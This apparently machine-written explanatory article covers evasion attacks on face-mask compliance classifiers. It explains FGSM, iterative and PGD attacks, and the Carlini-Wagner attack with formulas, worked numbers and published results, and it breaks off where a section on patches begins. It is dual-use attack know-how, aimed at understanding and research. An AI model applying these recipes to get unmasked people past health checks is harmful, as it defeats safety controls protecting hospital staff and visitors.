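# Evasion attacks on face-mask detectors: how adversarial images, patches and mask designs fool automated mask checks

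## What does a mask-compliance classifier do, and what counts as fooling it?

A mask-compliance classifier is an image-recognition model that labels a picture of a face as correctly masked, incorrectly masked or unmasked. Some models have only two labels. Research groups and companies built many mask classifiers from early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to require masks in hospitals, stations and other public places, and checking by eye required a guard at every door. The need has shrunk since then, but *A Review on Face Mask Recognition* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists laboratories, hospitals, mines and chemical plants as places where automatic checks are still useful.

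Someone who alters the picture, or what the camera sees, can sometimes make a model give the wrong label even if it makes almost no mistakes on ordinary test images. Computer-security researchers call this an evasion attack. Few studies directly examine evasion attacks on mask checks, and most of them date from 2020 to 2023, but there is a very large literature on attacks against image classifiers in general.

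### From the camera to the gate

Suppose a visitor walks up to a hospital entrance with a surgical mask pulled below the nose, and a camera by the door sends a picture to a computer. *Multiclass Mask Classification with a New Convolutional Neural Model* (Campos, Melin and Sánchez, 2023) describes a system that does this check on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The system first runs a face detector, which searches the whole picture and draws a rectangle around each face it finds. The software cuts out the rectangle, resizes it and subtracts average colour values. Only this crop goes to the classifier, which computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A lamp then lights green for a mask over the nose, mouth and chin, yellow for a badly worn mask, or red for no mask, so this visitor should get yellow.

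*Deep learning techniques for detecting and recognizing face masks* (Alturki, Alharbi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that alerts an administrator, rather than lighting a lamp, when it finds a person without a mask. A computer can just as easily keep a door shut until it gets the required label.

Designers also disagree about where to draw the line between labels. Campos and colleagues count a mask that hangs on the chin as no mask. The Thai system AiMASK, the subject of *Investigating public behavior with artificial intelligence-assisted detection of face mask wearing*, labels both badly worn and missing masks "unprotected". *Multistage Framework for Automatic Face Mask Detection Using Deep Learning* describes a system that first checks whether there is a mask and then whether it is worn properly. Some early models check only whether there is a mask, so a masked visitor whose nose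 is uncovered gets past them without using an evasion attack.

Some systems have no separate face detector. According to Zhang and colleagues, designers tend to crop out the face and then classify it at checkpoints, where one face fills a good-quality image. For crowds they prefer object detectors, which find and label all the faces in one step. Ding, Li and Yastremsky (2021), in *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data*, built both kinds. Their two-stage version processed 6 video frames a second, and the one-step version processed 52. The classifier in the two-stage version had scored 99.75% on test images, most of them with masks that software had drawn on. When they ran the two-stage version on a video of a walk across the Brooklyn Bridge, it missed many faces and gave the right label only when the person wore a blue medical mask and stood extremely close to the camera.

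Ding and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the face detector, which could fail when a person wore sunglasses or a hat as well as a mask. The classifier then never ran. They had only two videos and judged the results by eye, so this is thin evidence about which design is better. It does show that a two-stage mask check has two separate places to fail, and the face detector may well be the weaker one. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues report, every classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, while the steadiest face detector reached an average precision of 86.61% on masked faces. (Average precision combines how many of the real faces a detector finds with how many of its finds are real faces. It is a different measure from accuracy, so the size of the gap means little.)

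### How pixels become scores

The computer stores the crop as a grid of numbers. Ding and colleagues shrank their pictures to 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture becomes 49,152 numbers, which software commonly scales to run from 0 to 1.

Most mask classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights in its top row and matching negative weights in its bottom row gives a large sum wherever a bright strip lies above a dark one, as along the top edge of a dark mask on lighter skin. On a plain stretch of cheek, the sum is close to zero. The layer then sets negative sums to zero. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small block, which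 shrinks the grid of sums.

The next layer applies its own filters to the result, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to larger shapes such as a nose or a mouth. Campos and colleagues' network has four convolutional layers with pooling between them, and a final layer that combines the remaining values into three outputs. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled pictures through the network and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

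Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the standard last step in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A function called softmax takes the raw scores, called logits, raises the number e to the power of each one, and divides each result by the total. The resulting values are positive and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. If the visitor's crop produces raw scores of 1.0 for correctly masked, 3.0 for incorrectly masked and 0.5 for unmasked, softmax turns these into roughly 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07, and the yellow lamp comes on. If a change to the picture then moves the raw scores to 2.2, 2.0 and 0.5, the values become roughly 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, and the lamp turns green. The gate opens however small the lead is, unless the designer has set a minimum score.

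Training such a network from scratch takes a great many pictures, and in 2020 pictures of masked faces were scarce, especially faces with incorrectly worn masks. Most developers therefore used transfer learning. They took a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, kept most or all of its weights as a starting point, and trained it further on mask pictures. Filters that detect edges and textures are useful for almost any photograph, so a few thousand mask images can be enough for the network to learn the rest.

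*Multistage Framework for Automatic Face Mask Detection Using Deep Learning* starts from three networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) describes a classifier trained first on ImageNet, then on face recognition, and finally on only 3,835 mask images. *Hybrid Deep Feature Generation for Appropriate Face Mask Use Detection* uses two pre-trained networks that each turn a picture into 1,000 numbers, and a simpler classifier then works from the most informative of them. Using 2,075 images in total, this method reached 100% accuracy at telling mask from no mask, and 95.95% on the harder task that added badly worn masks as a third label.

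Transfer learning creates security risks. The popular pre-trained networks are public, so an outsider who guesses which one a mask checker was built on may already have much of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that relying on pre-trained models exposes organisations to tampering earlier in the supply chain.

### Kinds of attack

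Tampering of that sort is poisoning, not evasion. In NIST's taxonomy, a poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training pictures or interferes with the model's parameters. Slipping bare faces labelled "correctly masked" into the training data is one example. An evasion attack happens after training and changes only the input, as when somebody wears a peculiar mask to try to fool the finished system. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and later shows it to the camera. They require control over both the training data and the input, and an ordinary visitor at a hospital door has no access to the training data.

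Evasion attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit images and read the outputs, which may be scores or only the final label. NIST calls anything in between a grey-box attack, which probably includes attacks on a mask checker whose base network is public.

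Researchers often test the white-box case because it is the worst case for the defender. Carlini and Wagner argue that it is also realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the altered pictures against the original. White-box results are therefore relevant to outsiders, but they don't predict what an outsider could achieve, since pictures that fool the substitute sometimes fail against the original.

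An attack changes a picture x into x′, and the model gives x′ the label C(x′). A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label chosen in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) is any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks strictly less powerful and leave them out of their study.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack edits the image file, so the attacker needs access to the camera feed or the stored picture. A physical attack changes what the camera sees, for example with a printed mask or a sticker. NIST's examples of physical attacks come from related fields rather than mask detection: printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. They illustrate an added difficulty of physical attacks, which have to work despite changes in distance,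 angle and light and the limits of the camera. NIST also rates object detectors as harder to evade than plain classifiers, because the attacker has to fool the detector on many candidate rectangles at different scales. That should apply to one-step mask detectors too, though this is an inference from other kinds of object.

### How big is a change?

A digital attack is trivial if the attacker can alter the picture without limit, for example by pasting a photograph of a properly masked stranger over the real face. Researchers therefore state how much the altered picture may differ from the original, and Carlini and Wagner describe the three usual ways of measuring that difference. All three start from the differences between the old and new pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

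A greyscale picture might have four pixels, with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. One attack adds 0.05 to every pixel. Another adds 0.10 to only the first pixel.

| Measure | 0.05 added to all four pixels | 0.10 added to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total energy of the change (L2): square the differences, add them, take the square root | √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10 | √(0.10²) = 0.10 |
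| Number of pixels changed (L0) | 4 | 1 |

The two attacks have equal total energy, but the single-pixel attack makes a largest change twice as big and alters a quarter as many pixels. Calling one attack subtler than another is therefore meaningless without stating the measure.

Epsilon usually means the cap on how much any single value in an image can change. An epsilon of 0.01 lets each value move by up to one hundredth of the full range, or about two and a half of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If an attack changes all 49,152 values of a 128-by-128 colour crop by that amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 2.2. A larger crop would give a larger L2 norm for the same epsilon, which is a reason to distrust L2 figures reported without an image size.

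An adversarial patch, a small region with an optimised pattern, instead changes few pixels but can change them by any amount. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure of change is best, and note that none matches human perception perfectly. The choice matters less for anything a person wears, because a loud pattern on a mask is a huge change by any of these measures, yet passers-by will see it as fashion.

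### Which error does the attacker need?

A classifier with three labels can be wrong in six ways. Two are false passes, where an unmasked or incorrectly masked face is labeled "correctly masked". Two are false alarms, where a properly masked face is labeled "incorrectly masked" or "unmasked". The other two swap "incorrectly masked" and "unmasked", which makes no difference at a gate that requires a properly worn mask. The face detector can also miss a face, in which case no mask check takes place.

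A person who wants to avoid a mask rule needs a false pass. The textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, published by Packt, includes an exercise in which hospital visitors and staff might try to evade a mandatory mask check with attacks ranging "from the most aggressive to the most subtle". Ding and colleagues describe an older method that can be tricked by simply putting a hand over the lower face, because it looks for a nose and a mouth separately and counts a mask as properly worn if it finds neither.

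Whether a missed face also helps the rule-breaker depends on how the system uses the detector's output. It helps if the system only raises an alert for bare faces, since no alert is raised when the detector finds no face, but it doesn't help at a gate that opens only on the label "correctly masked".

False alarms don't help someone who is breaking the mask rule, but other people may want to cause them. Ding and colleagues worry that people could trigger them to wear out security staff or draw attention away from a real threat, and they think the political dispute over masks makes these systems more likely targets. They also say employers might dismiss workers after repeated maskless alerts, in which case a false alarm would harm someone who followed the rule.

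Someone hiding from face recognition instead wants to wear a mask that the detector misses. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study recognition systems that include a mask detector, which alerts the operator when a covered face makes the identity match unreliable. They optimise the printed pattern of a worn mask to push the detector towards the label "not masked" and the recognition system away from the wearer's identity. The "not masked" label counts as a success in their scenario, but at a hospital entrance it would be a false alarm that gets the wearer stopped. Such an attack is therefore not direct evidence that a person with no mask could walk through, which would have to be tested separately by pushing a bare face towards "masked".

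Untargeted attacks cause a similar confusion. In a hypothetical test on 100 unmasked faces, an attack changes 90 labels, 80 to "incorrectly masked" and 10 to "correctly masked". The success rate is 90%, but the gate opens for only ten people. A two-label system like AiMASK avoids this problem because the only wrong label for an unmasked person is "protected". With three labels, readers can't tell from accuracy under attack alone how many people got through, so the study also needs to report which label each face moved to.

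## How can changes too small to see flip the classifier's answer?

Training a mask classifier adjusts its weights to reduce its error. An attacker with full access to the model can keep the weights fixed and use the same calculus to work out how a small change to each pixel would alter the error, then adjust the pixels to increase it. An image has so many pixels that changing each one by less than a person would notice can be enough to flip the classifier's answer.

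### One step up the slope

Researchers call the measure of error the loss. For a classifier that ends in softmax, the usual choice is

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label y for the picture x. The hospital visitor with a mask below the nose got a probability of 0.82 for "incorrectly masked", which is the right label, so the loss was about 0.20. In the altered picture that probability fell to 0.41, and the loss rose to about 0.89.

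The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation computes all these rates in a single pass, starting at the loss and working back through the layers. With softmax, the rate for each raw score is the probability of its label, minus 1 if that label is the right one. For the visitor's picture, this gives +0.11 for "correctly masked", −0.18 for "incorrectly masked" and +0.07 for "unmasked", so the loss rises if the "incorrectly masked" score falls or either of the others rises. Backpropagation then works through the earlier layers to convert these three rates into rates for the pixels.

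Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most epsilon (ε). For a small change η the loss is roughly

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where g₁ to gₙ are the numbers in the gradient. Nothing links one term of this sum to another, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is to move every pixel value by the full epsilon, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative. This gives

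x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where "sign" replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is fast because it needs only one backpropagation per picture.

Here is the calculation for three made-up pixel values, with an epsilon of 0.009:

| Old value | Gradient | Sign | New value |
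|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.300 | +1 | 0.509 |
| 0.700 | −0.020 | −1 | 0.691 |
| 0.200 | +0.001 | +1 | 0.209 |

The third value has almost no influence on the loss, yet the attack changes it as much as the first. Because the cap applies to each pixel separately, changing it less would gain the attacker nothing. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.009 × (0.300 + 0.020 + 0.001), or about 0.003. This is negligible, but the attack becomes strong because such terms add up over an entire picture.

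The resulting pattern does not have to look like anything recognizable. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed it for a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, people could not readily see its connection to either digit. So an FGSM attack on a photograph of a bare face adds what looks like faint noise, if it is visible at all, rather than a faint image of a mask.

### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

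The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The gradient of the score is the list of weights. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, an FGSM step moves the score by ε × m × n. A larger picture has more inputs, so the score shifts further even though the cap on each pixel's change stays the same.

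Take a hypothetical two-label mask checker with a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the average weight have a size of 0.002, and let epsilon be 0.009. The score can then move by

150,528 × 0.009 × 0.002 ≈ 2.7.

In a classifier where a score of +2 means 88% confidence that the person is masked, the attack lowers that score to about −0.7, or 33% confidence. This flips the label, although every pixel value changes by less than one hundredth of its range.

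Random noise of the same strength barely changes this model's score. If each pixel value moves up or down by 0.009 at random, most of the effects cancel, and with equal-sized weights the score typically shifts by only about 0.007. The attack shifts the score nearly 400 times as far with changes of the same size. A mask classifier that works well with a grainy camera may therefore still fail against an attack that looks like grain.

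For linear models, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change that the cap allows. The simple classifier of 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack, though at a very large epsilon of 0.25. People can still read the attacked digits because the originals are practically black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that FGSM works on deep networks too. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, by shifting each pixel value by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

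The linear explanation has not held up in full. A common kind of network sets negative sums to zero. It consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the slope changes whenever one of those sums crosses zero. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its attacked copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that a straight line in the FGSM direction crosses more joins than a line in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

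FGSM can still work despite that objection, since it only needs the slope at the original picture to be a fair guide for a short distance. But the finding means that the calculation above illustrates how small changes accumulate and is not a reliable way to predict how a real mask classifier will behave. It also suggests improving FGSM by measuring the slope again along the way.

### Repeating the step

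Suppose the loss peaks when a certain pixel value has risen by 0.004. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.009 uses only the gradient at the starting point, where the loss is rising, so it raises the value by the full 0.009 and overshoots the peak. An attack that takes steps of 0.002 and recomputes the gradient after each one would reach the peak and then hover around it.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this repeated version the basic iterative method. It starts from the original picture, x₀ = x, and then applies

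xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and k counts the steps. "Clip" pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1. With an epsilon of 0.009 and steps of 0.004, a pixel value of 0.500 might go to 0.504, then to 0.508, and then to 0.512, which clipping reduces to 0.509. If the gradient changes sign before the third step, the value goes back to 0.504 instead.

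Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, which is 1/255 of the range from black to white in an ordinary image file. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε also measured in grey levels. An ε of 16 gives 20 steps, so the attack takes about twenty times as much computing as FGSM, though this is still a trivial amount for a single picture.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Researchers usually trace its use in this field to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats the attack as one half of a contest: the attack looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The update is

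xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) ),

where Π, the projection, replaces a picture that breaks the limit with the nearest picture that obeys it. When the limit is a cap on each pixel, projection is the same operation as clipping. Under a limit on the total energy of the change (L2), the projection shrinks the whole change in proportion. If the limit is 2.0 and the change has grown to 3.0, every pixel's change shrinks by a third. An attack under an L2 limit normally also replaces the sign with the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

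PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit instead of from the original picture. An attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result, which helps if the slope at the original picture happens to be flat or misleading. (The word "descent" is confusing, because the attack climbs the loss. Minimising the negative of the loss comes to the same thing.)

The benefit of repeating the step depends on epsilon. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy at an epsilon of just 2 grey levels, and accuracy stayed at about that level until epsilon reached 32. Larger values brought accuracy close to zero, mostly by making the pictures hard for people to recognise as well. Below an epsilon of 48, the basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM,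 and its finer changes left the picture recognisable. Inception v3 chooses among a thousand labels, many of them for similar breeds of dog, so these percentages don't carry over to a mask classifier with three labels.

All the formulas so far raise the loss for the right label and leave open which wrong label replaces it. Kurakin and colleagues also tested a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen label t:

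xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)) ).

An attack that targeted the label the model rated least likely made it misclassify most images, even at a fairly small epsilon. Somebody trying to get a bare face past a mask check would set the target label t to "correctly masked".

### What FGSM did to a mask classifier

*Untargeted white-box adversarial attack to break into deep learning based COVID-19 monitoring* (Sheikh and Zafar, 2023) gives the most detailed account of FGSM against a mask classifier. Sheikh and Zafar collected 14,535 images, some of them simulated, from existing datasets and the internet. The images showed 4,789 faces with a mask, 5,000 with an incorrectly worn mask and 4,746 without one. Half of the incorrectly worn masks sat on the chin, and the other half covered the mouth and chin but left the nose bare. Some of the unmasked faces had beards, long hair or a hand in front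 of them, so that the model would not learn to treat any covered face as masked.

Sheikh and Zafar used transfer learning to build their classifier from MobileNetV2, a compact public network designed for phones and similar devices, with weights already trained on ImageNet. They removed its last layer, froze the rest so that training could not alter it, and added four new layers, the last of which has one output per label. They trained the new layers on 93% of the images. The model correctly classified 95.83% of 1,053 test images (353 incorrectly masked, 350 masked and 350 unmasked).

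The attack used the single-step formula. The software resized each test image to 224 by 224 pixels, scaled the values, computed the loss against the true label, took the gradient with respect to the image, and added epsilon times the gradient's sign. Sheikh and Zafar ran the attack on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and a modest graphics card, and repeated the test at nine values of epsilon. The grey levels and image counts in the following table are calculated from their figures.

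| Epsilon | Grey levels (of 255) | Accuracy | Images still correct (of 1,053) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.83% | about 1,009 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 75.12% | 791 | 1.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 59.54% | 627 | 2.70 |
| 0.003 | 0.8 | 45.20% | 476 | 3.91 |
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 33.62% | 354 | 4.84 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 26.59% | 280 | 5.54 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 22.51% | 237 | 6.07 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 18.52% | 195 | 6.46 |
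| 0.008 | 2.0 | 16.33% | 172 | 6.76 |
| 0.009 | 2.3 | 14.53% | 153 | 6.98 |

Most of the drop in accuracy happens at very small perturbations. Accuracy falls below one half before any pixel has changed by a full grey level, and at an epsilon of 0.005 it is worse than guessing at random among the three labels. Sheikh and Zafar print an example at an epsilon of 0.010 and describe it as indistinguishable from the original. They did not test this with human viewers, but the description is plausible because a change of two or three grey levels in 255 is very hard to see in a photograph.

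The loss column provides a rough check on the linear example. The average loss rose by about 1.12 as epsilon increased from 0 to 0.001. Across 150,528 inputs, that rise implies an average gradient of at least 0.007 per input. This is more than three times the 0.002 assumed above, so real mask classifiers can evidently be steeper than the made-up one.

In a linear model, the loss of a confidently misclassified image rises at a steady rate as epsilon grows. In the same column, however, the rise per 0.001 of epsilon peaked at 1.45 and had shrunk to 0.22 by the last row. The most likely reason is that the direction computed at the clean image becomes less effective at raising the loss farther from that image. If so, an attack that recomputed the gradient would do better with the same epsilon. Software that caps the loss of a single image could also account for part of the flattening. Sheikh and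 Zafar left the basic iterative method, which recomputes the gradient at each step, for future work, so their 14.53% is best read as an upper limit on this model's accuracy under attack at an epsilon of 0.009.

### Which wrong label?

Sheikh and Zafar say the attack made the model label most test images "incorrect mask". In their example, the model labels a clean picture of a masked face "with mask" at 99.95% confidence and the attacked copy "incorrect mask" at 100%. A minimum confidence threshold would not have caught this error.

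They don't explain why so many of the errors are labeled "incorrect mask", but it may be because a badly worn mask looks like something between a properly worn mask and a bare face. That would make "incorrect mask" the nearest wrong answer for both of the other groups, and an untargeted attack tends to produce the nearest wrong answer.

The fall in accuracy from 95.83% to 14.53% does not measure false passes, because an unmasked visitor whose label changes to "incorrect mask" still sets off the alert. Only 153 images kept their correct label at an epsilon of 0.009, so at least 200 of the 353 incorrectly masked faces in the test set must have been mislabelled. Each one labelled "with mask" was a false pass. If "most of the test images" means more than half of the 1,053, the totals are consistent with anything from no false passes to about 370 among the 703 faces that the check should stop.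 That range is too wide to tell whether the attack is a serious way to get past a gate or mainly a way to cause disruption.

A targeted attack would probably produce more false passes, since the attacker would push every picture towards the label that lets people through. Sheikh and Zafar tested only untargeted attacks. They then retrained the model on attacked images, which restored its accuracy against the same attack to about 92%.

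### What the attacker has to control

The test gave the attacker a lot. Besides full access to the model, the attack had access to the numbers that go into it. The algorithm that Sheikh and Zafar print adds the change after resizing and scaling, and passes the result directly to the classifier. It has no step that rounds the values to whole grey levels, as saving an ordinary image file would. At an epsilon of 0.001 each value moves by about a quarter of a grey level, and rounding would erase most of that. The first rows of the table therefore describe an attacker who can reach into the software between the camera and the model. From about 0.004 upwards, an image file could carry a good part of the change, though it would still have to survive any cropping, resizing and compression on the way to the classifier. (The paper says that the scaling step divides by 225. That is presumably a misprint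 for 255, and if it isn't, the largest epsilon is 2.0 grey levels instead of 2.3.)

Before this study, Rahman, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, attacked a range of COVID-19 systems, including one that worked on live video. Sheikh and Zafar count six applications: a model that checks for masks in a live camera feed, X-ray reading, CT scan reading, social-distance monitoring, QR codes used as immunisation certificates, and a technique that highlights the parts of an image behind a model's answer. They list FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and several other methods among the tools used, along with Foolbox, a software library for running attacks.

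Rahman and colleagues concluded that models without a defence remain vulnerable. Their article covers all of this in eight pages, so it is better evidence of how widespread the weakness is than of how a particular mask checker fails. It also shows that researchers had raised the problem by August 2020, within months of the first pandemic mask detectors.

Haque (2024), in *A Fuzzy-Based Frame Transformation To Mitigate The Impact Of Adversarial Attacks*, built a video system with a separate face detector and a MobileNetV2 mask classifier. Applying FGSM while the system was running cut accuracy from 93% to 22%. The drop resembles the one on still images, which suggests that computing the attack in real time is not much of an obstacle, since FGSM needs only one backpropagation per face.

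Panigrahi, Sethy and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Real-Time Video Surveillance*, also used FGSM to fool a live mask detector, based on ShuffleNet V1, another compact network. Their epsilon was 0.13, which is about 33 grey levels if they measured it on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That would be about twice the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues chose because changes up to that size look like slight noise at most. The study shows that the attack can run on live video, but it is weak evidence about invisible changes.

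These studies are not fully independent of one another. Haque appears to be the Sheikh of the 2023 study, indexed under another part of the name. The same researcher also worked with Zafar on the black-box test in *Security Vulnerability in Face Mask Monitoring System* (Ul Haque, Zafar and Roshan, 2023). So most of the published accuracy figures for FGSM on mask classifiers come from one small group, and often from one network, MobileNetV2.

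Results from outside mask detection suggest that Sheikh and Zafar's model was not unusually fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to test five networks, including MobileNetV2, on photographs of skin lesions. Every network trained in the ordinary way was highly vulnerable. *Testing the limits* ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks on MobileNetV2 and four other networks, and found that some were more vulnerable than others. A mask checker built on a different network could therefore lose more or less accuracy than Sheikh and Zafar's did, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to protect it.

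It is much more doubtful whether such faint changes could work without access to the software. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, although they had done nothing to prepare the pictures for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), by contrast, reports that printing destroyed the changes made by plain FGSM and PGD at epsilons of 2 to 16 grey levels, and the classifier got the photographed pictures right. When the attack took the effects of printer and camera into account, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. That experiment used only six pictures, and the two studies used different printers and phones, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

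Neither study tested mask detection, and both printed the entire picture, so the attack could adjust every pixel the classifier would see. A visitor at a door can't do that, because the FGSM pattern for a face covers the eyes, the hair and any wall inside the crop. The pattern is also calculated for one particular photograph, so it no longer fits if the visitor turns their head.

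## How do conspicuous attacks compare with subtle ones?

A visitor who can't adjust every pixel can still change a small part of the picture drastically, for example by wearing a bright sticker on the cheek. Unlike faint noise, a sticker requires no access to the camera's software, but it is easy to see. Many attacks fall between these two, and making an attack harder to see usually makes it weaker or more fragile.

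A fictional hospital exercise in Serg Masís's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, which Packt published in 2021 and revised in 2023, covers attacks ranging from conspicuous to subtle. One of the largest hospital networks in the United States asks its security contractor to monitor whether visitors and staff wear masks correctly. The contractor struggles because the job takes guards away from dealing with intruders and combative patients. In Packt's *The approach*, the reader has to judge both whether each attack works and how credible it is as a threat.

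The exercise uses five attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and an adversarial patch. Packt lists two sources for the pictures. MaskedFace-Net is a public collection of faces with masks drawn on by software, some of them badly placed. The second source is a 2019 paper on generating artificial faces, which came with a large set of real face photographs. The original dataset has 210,000 images, and Packt's *Mission accomplished* recommends using all of them as a next step, which implies that the exercise used fewer.

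The undefended model did very badly against many of the attacks, though the same page describes the exercise as only a proof of concept. Which attacks a hospital should worry about depends largely on how each one works, and this overall result doesn't rank them.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD start with a limit, epsilon, and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t:

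minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t,

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Gradient methods can't handle this condition directly, because the label jumps. A picture that is very close to getting the label t satisfies the condition no better than one that is nowhere near. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a quantity f that falls gradually as the picture approaches the label t, and minimised

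‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Here ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 size of the change, Z denotes the raw scores, and the inner maximum runs over every label i except t. So f is the highest raw score among the other labels minus the target's raw score, and κ (kappa) is a setting that is normally zero.

In the original picture of the hospital visitor with a mask below the nose, "incorrectly masked" scored 3.0 and the target label, "correctly masked", scored 1.0, so f was 2.0. In the altered picture, the target scored 2.2 and "incorrectly masked" scored 2.0, so f was zero. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that once f is zero, only the size of the change, δ, is left to minimise. The optimiser shrinks δ until the label is about to flip back.

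The constant c sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the new label regardless of the size of the change. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the optimisation in a binary search for the smallest c that succeeded. This takes far more computation than FGSM's single backpropagation, but none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per picture.

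An attack that minimises L2 makes a smaller L2 change than FGSM because it hardly touches pixels that have little effect on the score. In the earlier example, the three pixel values have gradients of 0.300, −0.020 and 0.001. If the label flips once the score has moved by 0.0029, FGSM has to move all three values by 0.009, which gives an L2 size of 0.0156. The L2-minimising attack moves each value in proportion to its gradient, by about +0.0096, −0.0006 and +0.00003. This gives an L2 size of 0.0096, which is 38% less.

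But the first pixel now moves by slightly more than 0.009, so FGSM did better by the L∞ measure. Carlini and Wagner also built a version for that measure, which Masís's exercise uses, according to Packt. It penalises every pixel change above a threshold, lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it, and stops when it can't lower the threshold any further. It has an advantage over FGSM because it follows the model's curved surface in many small steps.

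Carlini and Wagner compared the L∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Each cell gives the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over the successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

| Label the attacker wants | Carlini and Wagner | Basic iterative method | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.004, 100% | 0.004, 100% | 0.004, 100% |
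| One chosen at random | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.064, 2% |
| The least likely one | 0.01, 100% | 0.03, 98% | 0% |

The three methods succeed equally often when any wrong label will do, but they differ when the attacker needs a particular label, as someone seeking a false pass does. FGSM's 2% success rate probably understates its chances against a mask check, which has far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, FGSM reached a randomly chosen label 51% of the time, with an average change of 0.029. Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.013.

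Such a small change is fragile. With κ at zero, the attack generally stops close to the decision boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes, so a slight disturbance can push the picture back across. Even rounding the pixel values to whole grey levels weakened Carlini and Wagner's results, and they sometimes needed an extra search to fix this. Raising κ makes the attack more robust, but it also makes the change larger and easier to see. With κ at 2, the optimiser continues until the target label leads by 2 points, which in a two-label model means 88% confidence.

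### A patch that works in many positions

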